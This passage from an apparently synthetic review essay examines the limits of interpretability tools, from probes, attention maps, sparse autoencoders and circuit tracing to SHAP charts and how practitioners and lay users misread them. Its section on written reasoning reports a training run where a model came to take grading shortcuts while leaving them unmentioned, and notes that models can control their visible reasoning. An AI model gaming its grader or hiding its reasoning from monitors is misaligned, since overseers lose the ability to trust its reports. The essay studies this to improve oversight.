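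Other claims held up only in a weaker form. With probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. Another test used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m, a small language model. The vectors that the model assigns to words before its first layer already accounted for about 45% of the variance. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained model was clearly ahead by the last layers, so training had added something, but much less than a comparison with random guessing would suggest.

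### Attention maps and word properties

Attention maps are popular because they seem to show a language model relating words to one another. Each layer contains several attention heads. For every token i, a head assigns weights to the tokens, which add up to 1, and calculates

output for token i = Σ (weight on token j) × (value of token j)

where a token's value is a list of numbers calculated from its current representation. The map shows the weights. If a head puts a weight of 0.8 on "dog" when it processes "Labradoodle", readers tend to conclude that the model has recognised a Labradoodle as a kind of dog.

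An attention weight of 0.8 on "dog" doesn't by itself show that the head is using that word. If the value vector for "dog" is close to zero, multiplying it by 0.8 passes on almost nothing. Each layer also mixes information from other positions into the position of "dog", so a head in a late layer that attends there may be picking up something about the start of the sentence.

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, set out to study how language models represent such relations between words, but ended up testing the methods instead. By the middle layers, the representation at a token's position was far from the token's original vector. The maps also still looked linguistically structured after the researchers shuffled the tokens' vectors, added noise to the attention calculation or swapped positions. They give no numbers for either result. The first result also doesn't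 show that the word's meaning was lost, since a vector could move away from its starting point and still carry that meaning in another form. The second is more worrying because it resembles the case of the saliency maps that looked much the same after the model's weights were randomized.

They also tested property inference, which tries to predict human descriptions of a word from the model's vector for it. For "dog", these might include having fur and being an animal. Researchers often treat accurate predictions as evidence that the model has this knowledge. The study measured accuracy with F1, which is 1 if a method finds all the right properties and no wrong ones. On a standard set of 541 concepts, the results were as follows:

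| Properties to predict | F1 | Methodological ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Real properties | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Real properties with random category words | 0.23 | not given |
| Shuffled properties | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Random noise | 0.01 | not given |

The ceiling is the score for predicting the properties from the properties themselves, so it shows how little any vector could achieve with this procedure. Replacing the category words, such as "animal", with random ones hardly lowered the score. The score of 0.25 is therefore not evidence that BERT encodes the fact that a dog is an animal. But the test left the other properties intact, and they may account for most of the score.

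Shuffling the properties lowered the score from 0.25 to 0.10. On two other sets of properties, the score fell from 0.18 to 0.06 and, on a different scale, from 0.74 to 0.30. Abdelhalim and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe the shuffled scores as nearly the same as the originals. The vectors seem to contain some information about real properties, but we can't tell from the scores which properties, or how much of the score comes from the structure of the data set.

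### Splitting activity into concepts

Probes can find only what researchers already thought to look for. Another approach starts from the network and examines what each part responds to. The natural place to begin is a single unit, one of the numbers that a layer calculates. But researchers have found units in image classifiers that each respond to cat heads, cars and bees. Someone who looked only at the cat pictures would call such a unit a cat detector and would not expect it to respond to a car.

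One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more concepts than they have units. Each concept would correspond to a direction, meaning a particular combination of activity across many units, so each unit would help represent many concepts.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It approximates the activity x as a sum of candidate concepts,

x ≈ z1·d1 + z2·d2 + …

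where each d is a direction and each z is the strength of that candidate. Training chooses the directions and strengths to minimise

squared error of the approximation + λ × (sum of the strengths)

The second term pushes most strengths to zero, so only a few candidates are active at a time. Researchers then name each candidate after the kind of text that activates it, such as "legal terminology". A named candidate is a direction that helps to rebuild the activity and tends to be active in texts of a certain kind. Readers often also assume that it is one of the model's own concepts, and that the list of candidates is a list of what the model can represent.

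The penalty on strengths can itself produce concepts that the network doesn't have. Suppose a network stores "red" as (1, 0) and "car" as (0, 1), so that a red car is (1, 1). An autoencoder can rebuild this with a "red" candidate and a "car" candidate, each at strength 1, for a total of 2. It can also use a third candidate halfway between them, of length 1 like the others, at a strength of 1.41. Both versions rebuild the activity perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty. If red cars are common enough, the autoencoder will produce a "red car" concept, although the network only combines two simpler ones.

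Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how often autoencoders find the right directions. They made artificial activity from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four leading types of autoencoder on it. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real language models, the autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance in the activity, but three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

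When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Another type recovered 3 of 3,200 but still explained about 67% of the variance. The method can therefore work, but the share of variance explained doesn't show whether it has.

Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with deliberately weakened ones. In one weakened version, the candidate directions were random and fixed. In another, they had to stay close to a random starting point, and in a third, the patterns that activate each candidate were largely random. On activity from Gemma 2 2B, the weakened versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. The weakened versions scored 0.69 against 0.72 when researchers used single candidates to detect known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 when they used candidates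 to edit the model's output.

These results are weaker evidence against autoencoders than they seem, because the handicapped versions still learned something. Training adjusted whichever parts were free, and even the directions that had to stay close to random ones could move quite far. Their cosine similarity with their starting point had to be at least 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction within this limit can have a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to its start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The experiment still shows that high scores on the usual tests are not enough to establish that an autoencoder has found the model's concepts.

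### Testing a claim by intervening

The best defence of mechanistic interpretability is that researchers can not only find patterns in a network's activity but also change that activity and see whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a tiny network to show how this helps and how it can go wrong.

The network takes an input x, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy x, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A researcher wants to find the circuit, meaning the part of the network that computes the output. A common test is to set everything outside a proposed circuit to 0 and check whether the output stays the same. The last two columns of the table show what happens if the researcher also forces one of the nodes to 1.

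| Proposed circuit | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 0, A forced to 1 | x = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (the whole network) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three proposals all match the network perfectly on ordinary inputs. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, so a researcher who tried A first could conclude that A produces the output. Another who switched off only A would see no change in the output and might conclude that A does nothing. The duplicated features discussed earlier had the same problem, since each had an importance of zero once the other was known.

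Forcing the nodes settles the question, because only the whole network matches in every column. A and B are always equal unless forced, so forcing one creates a state that never occurs by itself, much as shuffling one of two identical features does. This is a weaker objection here because the researcher is asking how the network works, not what its features show about the world.

Choosing the right intervention was easy in this case because the whole network was visible at a glance. In large networks, when researchers switch off one part, other parts often take over (the hydra effect). Nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal these backups. Interventions can also mislead by activating a route that the network doesn't normally use. Some methods that match a network's internal activity to a proposed algorithm can find a match in a random network.

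*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes treating explanations as statistical estimates. This is close to Bordt and colleagues' view of explanations as statistics, but it adds questions about interventions. A researcher first states which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure a wrong answer. The error of an explanation is then

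average over the questions of (distance between the network's answer and the explanation's answer)

If the questions are only the first two columns of the table, "A only", "B only" and "A and B" all have an error of 0. If all four columns count equally, "A only" and "B only" each have an error of 1/4, and only "A and B" still has an error of 0. When several explanations remain tied, the paper recommends that researchers report all of them instead of picking one.

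It also distinguishes four ways a finding can go wrong:

- The result may be due to chance, as it was for the salmon.
- Even the best of the allowed explanations may fit the network badly.
- Several conflicting explanations may fit equally well, as "A only" and "B only" do on ordinary inputs.
- The measurement may not match the claim, for example if a probe can read sentiment from a layer and someone reports that the network calculates sentiment there.

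More data and proper corrections deal with the first problem, and comparisons with random networks deal with much of the last. The paper describes the third as the most serious, because collecting more of the same data won't distinguish between explanations that fit it equally well.

Researchers who believe that a network implements one particular algorithm, and that their job is to find it, have as much reason as anyone to check for ties between explanations. They may feel that this proposal concedes too much, but they also need evidence that rules out the other candidates. A stronger objection is that requiring error bars for every hunch would hinder exploratory work, so the paper exempts research that only generates hypotheses. The checks also need not take much computation. Comparing a finding with 20 random versions of a network is enough for a p-value just below 0.05, and some kinds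 of random version require no retraining.

### How much of a model the tools explain

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) applies these ideas to full-sized language models by replacing hard-to-read parts of a model with a more readable component trained to imitate them. Researchers then follow the steps of the calculation for one prompt and draw them as a graph. If the prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph might show a step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin.

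The graph describes the replacement model, which is only a proxy, though readers naturally take it as a picture of what the original model did. But here researchers can check the proxy by replacing the activity for Texas with the activity for California in the original model and seeing whether the answer becomes Sacramento. If it does, they have good evidence for that step, though the model may also use other routes that the graph leaves out.

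Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that even on short, simple prompts the method captured only a fraction of the computation in its model Claude. It added that some mechanisms in the graphs may be artefacts of the tools. Each graph covers a single prompt, so researchers have to show that the same steps occur on other prompts to make a general claim about the model.

In results from 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful requests to a language model. Some of the requests were disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. They tested the detectors on kinds of jailbreak absent from training. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect. A detector that used a single candidate concept from an autoencoder couldn't fit even the training data. One that used about 20 candidates could,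 but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Further training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's approximation of the activity instead of the activity itself. These probes did significantly worse on the new jailbreaks, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information about harmful intent. Even an autoencoder that explains a high share of the variance may therefore omit the information a safety team needs.

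A good average score can hide a similar gap. Researchers often rate how interpretable a random sample of candidates is and report the average. Suppose 99 of 100 candidates are clear but rarely active, and the last is unclear and active on half of all tokens. The average looks excellent, but the description fails on half of the tokens. Smith and colleagues suggest weighting each candidate by how often it is active.

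The team gave research on autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool, partly because they had revealed a flaw in its data. The harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and a detector could have learned that difference instead of the harm. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods were about as good at spotting such patterns. These results weaken the case for autoencoders, but not for looking inside the network, since the probe that performed better did that too.

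Even the successful probe shows only that a formula can detect harmful requests from the model's activity. It doesn't establish that the model has a concept of harm, and Smith and colleagues note that the probe may be combining many smaller concepts. The probe is therefore adequate for a company that only wants an alarm, but not for a researcher who wants to know why the model refuses some requests.

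Smith and colleagues doubt that sparse autoencoders will ever find a complete list of a model's true concepts, and they are unsure that such a list exists. They argue that researchers can do without one, because a decent approximation of part of the calculation may be enough to debug a strange failure or find out whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims. This seems right, and most sciences have progressed this way. But the approximation has to include the part that matters, and researchers can't tell whether it does from the share of the model it explains. A better check is to try the tool on a task with a known answer and compare it with a simple alternative, as the team did here.

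### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is the easiest description of a model to read because it's in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls it a boon for safety researchers but also questions whether it is faithful. The text shows what the model wrote before answering. Readers tend to assume that it also contains all the reasons for the answer, and that the model would have answered differently without them.

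Written reasoning differs somewhat from the commentary from a separate model that Lipton described, because the model reads its own text as it continues, so the text can affect the answer. Researchers can test this by changing a step and letting the model continue. If the answer stays the same however they change the step, the step probably wasn't a reason for it. Even when the text does affect the answer, it may leave out other influences.

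Training can widen this gap. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by exploiting a weakness in the grading. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training:

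- words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent,
- signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent, and
- the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The number of hidden shortcuts may have roughly quadrupled, although someone who monitored only the wording would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. For every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it left about 11 unmentioned. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs of them did, the model took 126 at the end and left about 46 unmentioned.

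This was one small run and not part of any model Google released. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the change. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the case to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A penalty on the text teaches a model what not to write, which makes the text less useful for finding out what the model does.

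Avoiding such penalties may not be enough, because some models have considerable control over their written reasoning. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored higher than all current models on a test of this ability in October 2026, but nobody noticed the ability when the model was released because the test did not exist yet.

Models may also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), a Slashdot repost of a September 2026 TechCrunch article, reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique that lets it work outside the usual step-by-step thinking. Researchers would have to rely more on the model's internal activity to follow such reasoning. Early attempts to do this have run into a familiar problem, because the internal steps that looked like thoughts often turned out not to cause the answers.

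## What unsupported conclusions do practitioners draw?

Many people who use interpretability tools at work never look inside a model. They install a popular package and read its charts, and even trained data scientists often conclude more than the charts support. The best-known evidence, which is fairly old, comes from a three-part study, *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020).

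Kaur and colleagues interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems they often ran into. They then built six such problems into an exercise with 1994 American census data, in which a model predicts who earned more than $50,000 a year. Eleven data scientists worked through it. Six had a generalised additive model (GAM), whose curves they could read directly, and five had SHAP charts of an opaque model with about the same accuracy. All had a printed tutorial on their tool.

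| Problem | How it appeared in the exercise | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | a question about whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases | a request to improve the model using 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |
| Missing values | age replaced by 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| The same feature twice | education included in two forms | 3 of 11 |
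| Arbitrary categories | weekly working hours grouped into broad bands | 3 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | federal employees listed under three names | 1 of 11 |

The researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing a problem, but participants noticed only about 2.5 of the six on average. They rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

One problem they overlooked was the missing ages. Analysts often replace missing values with the average, but here the researchers did so only for high earners. Suppose a data set of 1,000 people includes 240 high earners, and 8 of the 25 people aged 38 are among them. If 24 other high earners have their missing ages filled in as 38, the share of high earners at that age rises from 32% to 65%, and a model will learn that 38-year-olds are unusually likely to be high earners. One participant saw the resulting spike in the GAM's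 curve and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". The spike was a reason to check the data, even though the curve correctly showed what the model had learned.

The third part was a survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and tools. Only 5.6% could accurately explain what the scores meant on a chart for a single prediction, and 1.9% could do so for the chart that ranked features for the whole model. About half did not understand the scores at all and often mistook them for the model's predictions or the recorded outcomes. This is a strict test, since someone can correctly pick out the top feature without being able to define its score.

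For 97 of these participants, Kaur and colleagues had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared at the top. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable. The researchers planned forty comparisons and did not correct for their number, but this drop in confidence was much too large to be due to chance. However, these participants did not voice suspicions significantly more often than the others, and they rated the model about as ready for use. About two thirds of all survey participants gave it a rating above neutral.

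More experienced participants read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model, but experience did not guarantee an accurate reading. One participant with two months' experience spotted the suspicious ages, while another with four years saw no problems in a scrambled chart.

In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) classify explanation failures by whether they come from the system or the user. A system's explanation can mislead because the model is wrong or the explanation doesn't match it, or it can contradict itself or another explanation. Failures on the user's side occur when the explanation has a form she didn't want, clashes with what she already knows, or triggers a cognitive bias, such as the tendency to find longer explanations more plausible. Several failures can occur at once, which makes it hard for developers to find the cause.

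This typology counts a conflict with the user's knowledge as a failure, although Bove and colleagues accept that such a conflict can expose a fault in the model. The participant who accepted the age spike had a different problem, because they saw no conflict with what they knew. It therefore also helps to ask which step in the user's reasoning went wrong.

### From one case to all cases

A local explanation covers one prediction, so a pattern in a handful of them may not hold for the whole model. In Kaur's exercise, eight of the eleven data scientists recognised that they couldn't work out how to improve a model from 20 misclassified people, but the other three did not. Average confidence fell below 5 out of 7 only on this question, so data scientists seem warier of this step than of most others.

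Practitioners may be less wary of generalising from local explanations when software does it for them. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2022) point out in *Summarize with Caution* that many common tools rank features for a whole model by averaging the absolute values of the local scores, although the local methods were not designed for this.

Such an average can hide a feature that matters a lot to a few people. Suppose a past bankruptcy lowers a credit score by 50 points, and 2% of applicants have one. If the model simply adds up the effects of its features, the SHAP value for bankruptcy is −49 for these applicants and 1 for everyone else. The average absolute value is 0.02 × 49 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.96. A feature that moves everyone's score up or down by only 3 points would rank higher.

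*Summarize with Caution* warns that relying too much on averages may be especially harmful where people use explanations to promote fairness. A survey participant in the study by Kaur and colleagues looked at the top features in a SHAP chart and concluded that ethnic and gender bias had little effect on the model. But ethnicity can have a low average score and still strongly affect predictions for a small minority, and other features may carry the same information.

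### From importance to direction of change

Dennis Collaris and Hilde Weerts interviewed data scientists about what they expected a local importance score to tell them. In *Data scientists don't always ask questions persistently enough* (2022), an article in Eindhoven University of Technology's news site Cursor, the two researchers reported that many interviewees expected information that the methods do not provide.

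The name "feature importance" covers two kinds of methods. Gradient-based methods measure how the prediction changes when a feature changes slightly. Ablation-based methods remove the feature's value, for example by replacing a person's age of 25 with each of the other possible ages, and measure how much the prediction changes on average. Weerts explains that a high ablation score shows that being 25 matters, but not how the prediction would change if the person were younger or older.

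Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of illness for a 25-year-old, and an average risk of 18% when the analyst substitutes other ages. Age then gets a score of −8 percentage points. This score fits a model in which risk rises steadily with age, so that a 20-year-old would have an even lower risk, but it fits equally well with one in which risk is lowest at 25.

Some interviewees expected importance scores to combine both kinds of method, which Collaris calls "totally incompatible". A later paper, *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026), names the properties that people mix up. Additivity means that SHAP values add up. Actionability means that a small change to an important feature will affect the prediction, which holds for LIME but not always for SHAP.

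If a lender approves everyone with an income above $50,000, and half of all applicants qualify, an applicant who earns $80,000 has a SHAP value of 0.5 for income. Her income fully explains the approval, but a $1,000 change in it would not affect the decision.

People also infer causes from feature importance. The survey participant who saw little sign of bias also approved of the model's score for widowed people, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit, although the chart had no information about inheritance. Sarpong and Commey say that confusing attribution with causal effect is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields. Their paper compares the methods mathematically, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is in published work.

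### From a convincing picture to a faithful one

An explanation can persuade people without showing whether the model is any good. *Trust in Data Science* (2020) describes how a corporate team presented a model predicting which customers would leave, along with a list of the features it relied on most. The business team judged the results solely by this list. When some of the rankings contradicted their expectations, the project manager reminded them that models do not approach data as people do. Another suggestion was that a feature might have become less important over time.

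A ranking that matched expectations was therefore taken as support for the model, and one that didn't was taken as a sign that the model had noticed something people had missed. This meant that no ranking could have counted against the model. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* warns that using importance scores in this way invites confirmation bias. No standard procedure turns Shapley values into a statement about a model's behaviour, so developers rely on their own idea of what the values mean. Weerts has also noticed that people assume a result is right if it looks logical. If it doesn't, they look for an obscure reason or attribute it to the model's complexity.

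Doctors have a similar problem with heatmaps of medical images. Suppose a network predicts pneumonia and the heatmap highlights part of the left lung. The network may have responded to a cloudy patch there, to the outline of the heart, or to a texture produced by the scanner. The heatmap shows which area affected the prediction, but not which feature in that area. The doctor has to guess, and she will naturally guess the sign she would have looked for herself.

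Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, conclude that current methods are unlikely to provide the trust and transparency people hope for in decisions about individual patients. Babic and colleagues made a related criticism in *Science* the same year. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they used the term "ersatz understanding" for the false impression that an explanation has made an opaque model clearer.

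Researchers have compared heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a common gradient-based method, with radiologists' work on chest X-rays. AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'* reports that the heatmaps scored 24% worse than a human benchmark on average overlap, and that the gap was largest for abnormalities that were small or complex in shape. Yet some clinics already use such maps for quality assurance, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*.

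Poor overlap doesn't prove that the maps are unfaithful. If the network relied on something outside the abnormal area, a faithful map should miss that area too. For quality assurance, however, a map that misses the abnormality doesn't show whether the network or the map is at fault, and even when a map covers the abnormality, the network may have responded to the wrong thing there.

Even reviewers who know about unfaithful heatmaps can recommend a check that doesn't detect them. *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma* (2026) warns that heatmaps can be persuasive without being faithful, and therefore advises researchers to compare them with experts' markings, among other tests. But a heatmap can match an expert's markings without reflecting what the network computed.

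*Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* reports that clinicians especially want an explanation when the software disagrees with them, and that heatmaps are one suggested way to provide it. But if a doctor sees nothing wrong in the highlighted area, she can't tell from the map whether the network detected a sign she missed or made a mistake.

### From agreement to truth

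One of Kaur's participants ran a statistical test on the average ages in the census data, found that the result matched the SHAP chart, wrote "All's good!" and then gave the highest possible confidence ratings. But the researchers had altered some of the ages, and both the test and the chart relied on them. Two methods that use the same faulty data can produce matching results without revealing the fault.

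Bove and colleagues cite proposals to merge several explanation methods into one, or to use disagreement between methods as a measure of uncertainty. These proposals could catch an error that affects only one method, such as random noise in LIME, but they would not have caught the altered ages, since the methods would probably have agreed about them.

Popularity is even weaker evidence than agreement between methods. The same participant reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another admitted not fully understanding SHAP values but assumed that such a popular tool must show them for a reason.

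### Why the errors persist

Moshkovitz and colleagues blame research priorities. They examined 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences, most of them from 2023 and 2024. A new method was the main contribution of 77% of the papers, but only 11% formally defined what they meant by explainability. While 56% tested for faithfulness, only 11% included a user study to test whether explanations helped anybody.

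A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, coded the papers by answering 20 yes-or-no questions about what each one claimed. The researchers checked 25 of its answers and agreed with 22. A 12% error rate hardly affects the finding that most papers propose methods, but the 11% figures for user studies and formal definitions are only rough, because the error rate is as large as they are. With so few checks, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 96%. The figure for user studies is probably more reliable, because a user study is easier to identify than a formal definition.

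User studies were somewhat more common, at nearly 20%, in a smaller sample from two conferences on computer vision and language. They are also more common in research on human-computer interaction, which the survey left out. Practitioners could therefore find more evidence about users than they would expect from the 11%, but they would have to look beyond the conferences where most new methods appear.

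The group also surveyed 34 people who had used post-hoc methods. When asked why they chose a method, 52.9% cited ease of use or good documentation, 47.1% cited its popularity, and only 29.4% cited rigorous research behind it. Weerts similarly says that data scientists see a nice package with many users and import it.

Of the respondents, 44.1% did not know how to judge the quality of an explanation, and 23.5% (eight people) had not evaluated its correctness. Five of those eight assumed the explanation was correct because it matched their expectations. Another 44.1% of respondents compared explanations with expert knowledge. This is better than no check, but it can lead people to reject an accurate explanation of a bad model or accept an inaccurate one that makes the model look good.

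User studies can give higher scores to explanations that persuade users than to those that match the model, so running more studies would not automatically solve the problem. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, adds that publication can make this worse, because journals and conferences will publish the methods that score best with users, and other researchers will copy them, perhaps without knowing why they scored well.

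Moshkovitz and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty by asking researchers to measure whether people do a task better with an explanation, rather than whether they find it plausible or satisfying. By this standard, a chart that persuaded data scientists to deploy a faulty model would fail, even if they liked it.

### Evidence that the tools help

Most of the 34 respondents were satisfied with the tools. Fifteen (44.1%) said the methods had helped them significantly, another 32.4% said moderately, and only one reported no help. This is some evidence against the view that the tools are useless, but it isn't strong. Even if the sample was random, the result is compatible with a true share of significantly helped users from 29% to 61%, and people who liked the tools may have been readier to respond. About 70% of the respondents were academics, and only six worked in industry. Kaur's participants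 also show that people can be enthusiastic about charts they misunderstand.

The same position paper opens by claiming that explanations "rarely influence real-world workflows". That is hard to reconcile with so many satisfied respondents, unless much of the benefit comes from informal uses that never become part of a regular process. Debugging, which 52.9% of the respondents named as a goal, may be one such use. An explanation can help a developer even if it is partly wrong, because she can test what it suggests. Some of Kaur's survey participants used the charts this way. One asked what was happening with the 37- and 38-year-olds, and those who investigated such oddities tended to argue against deploying the model.

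In Kaur's survey, people who used the GAM answered factual questions about the charts more accurately than people who used SHAP, and found the task less demanding.

*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends the field against its critics. The two sides may disagree less than their titles suggest, since *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor medical systems for flaws and biases. An auditor can follow up a suspicious heatmap by testing the system on hundreds of other images, but a doctor usually has to decide about a patient without such tests.

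## Do non-experts notice what a description leaves out?

Non-experts understand what an explanation says fairly well, but they rarely notice what it leaves out. Unlike an auditor, a loan applicant or a patient usually can't test the model on other cases, and has to work out alone what the explanation does and doesn't show. The data scientists in Kaur's study often failed at this despite their training.

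*EUCA* (2021) asked non-experts about different forms of explanation. One participant, thinking about how to improve her health, looked at a feature attribution chart and said "you could target the biggest factors". The chart didn't show how changing those factors would affect the prediction or her health.

### Stated and unspecified information

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, separately tested how people read stated information, which the explanation contains, and unspecified information, which is relevant but which they can't get from the explanation.

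The researchers trained two readable models, a decision tree and a logistic regression, on medical records to predict who has a high risk of diabetes. A logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. Because both models were readable, the researchers could make sure that every explanation was correct and rule out unfaithful explanations as the cause of any misreading.

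The 200 participants were British, and 79% said they knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each saw one of the two models and four explanations of it:

- a chart of how much the model relies on each feature overall (feature importance),
- a decision surface, which is a map of one person's predicted risk as two features vary and the rest stay fixed,
- a counterfactual, and
- the model's structure, meaning the tree itself or the formula with its weights.

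To stop people from combining the explanations, the researchers presented each one as belonging to a different person and a different disease.

Participants judged two statements about each explanation as true, false or impossible to infer. In one counterfactual, a high-risk person would have been low-risk with a glucose level of 150 and a body mass index (BMI) of 29. Because the explanation gives the smallest change that works, participants could infer that a BMI of 29 alone would not have been enough, so this counts as stated information. But the counterfactual did not show whether glucose and BMI were the most influential of the seven features, so the right answer to that statement was "cannot infer".

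| Explanation | Unspecified information | Right about stated information | Right about unspecified information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | whether the two features shown matter most | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | whether a feature raises or lowers the risk | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | whether the two features listed matter most | 53% | 39% |
| Model structure | which feature matters most for one person | 50% | about 27% |

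The three approximate figures follow from the coefficients of the paper's statistical model. Picking one of the three answers at random would be right a third of the time, so people did worse than chance on unspecified information with every explanation except the counterfactual.

They did so mainly because they avoided the answer "cannot infer". It was correct for four of the eight statements, but the average participant chose it only 1.9 times. Together with the accuracy figures, this implies that people chose it for roughly 28% of the statements where it was right and 19% of those where it was wrong. Many who did choose it were probably just unsure.

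Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. On stated information, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong. On unspecified information, people who misread the feature importance and model structure explanations were significantly more confident than those who recognised the explanations' limits. The difference was not significant for the other two explanations.

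The study by Xuan and colleagues supports the safer conclusion that understanding what an explanation shows doesn't protect people from misreading it. They go further and conclude that explanations which are easier to understand are also easier to misread. Participants did find decision surfaces and feature importance the easiest to understand, and they did badly on what these leave out. But the evidence for a general rule is thin, because it comes from only four explanations, each tested with different statements. Participants found the model structure hardest to understand, yet they did not do significantly better on what it leaves out than on what the two easy explanations leave out. Participants who understood more of the stated information also did not do significantly worse on the unspecified information.

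Some of the statements also make the misreading look worse than it was. One said that, according to the model, increasing a person's BMI and age would increase the predicted risk of diabetes. The chart didn't show this, but most people have heard that diabetes risk rises with BMI and age, so some participants may have answered from general knowledge. A group that saw the statements without any explanation would have shown how often people did so.

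The question about the model's structure has a different problem, because it asks which feature has "the most impact" on a prediction and that phrase has no single definition. A printed tree contains the whole model, so the undefined phrase is the only reason a reader can't answer. Many participants mistakenly chose the feature at the top of the tree, but the mistake is understandable, since experts also disagree about importance scores.

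### The feeling of understanding

People also tend to overrate how well they understand things in general. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, then to explain how the devices work. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in people who use SHAP values in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*. Participants played private lenders on a fictional website and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a random forest's prediction of the risk of default. Red cells marked features that raised the predicted risk, and blue cells marked features that lowered it. Participants could also look up the exact SHAP values, load new requests or invent applicants.

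Forty people did this on a video call with a researcher, and 107 did it online by themselves. At each stage they rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7:

| Stage | With a researcher | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test of their understanding | 4.10 | 4.63 |
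| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. Six asked participants to place an applicant's predicted risk in one of five ranges, and two asked them to pick the riskiest or safest of three applicants. Guessing would give 6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3 = 1.87 correct answers on average. The group with a researcher averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66. Both groups had learned something, but much less than they thought.

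The online group ended up rating their understanding lower than before they had seen any SHAP values. This may not reflect an illusion, because a bad result on any hard test would probably lower people's opinion of themselves. The other group's drop from 4.60 to 3.95 is better evidence of one, because those participants had received no results and had only tried to put their understanding into words. Online participants showed no significant drop at that stage, but they had spent less than four minutes exploring the table, against almost ten in the other group, and may have put less thought into the writing too.

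The study doesn't show whether the SHAP values helped, because everyone had seen them before taking the test. People struggled because SHAP values explain one prediction at a time, and participants had to guess which patterns would hold for other applicants. One noticed that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk and took this as a rule, without seeing that another feature was also involved. Some assumed that if two dependants raised the risk, more would raise it further, and called the model illogical when that didn't happen.

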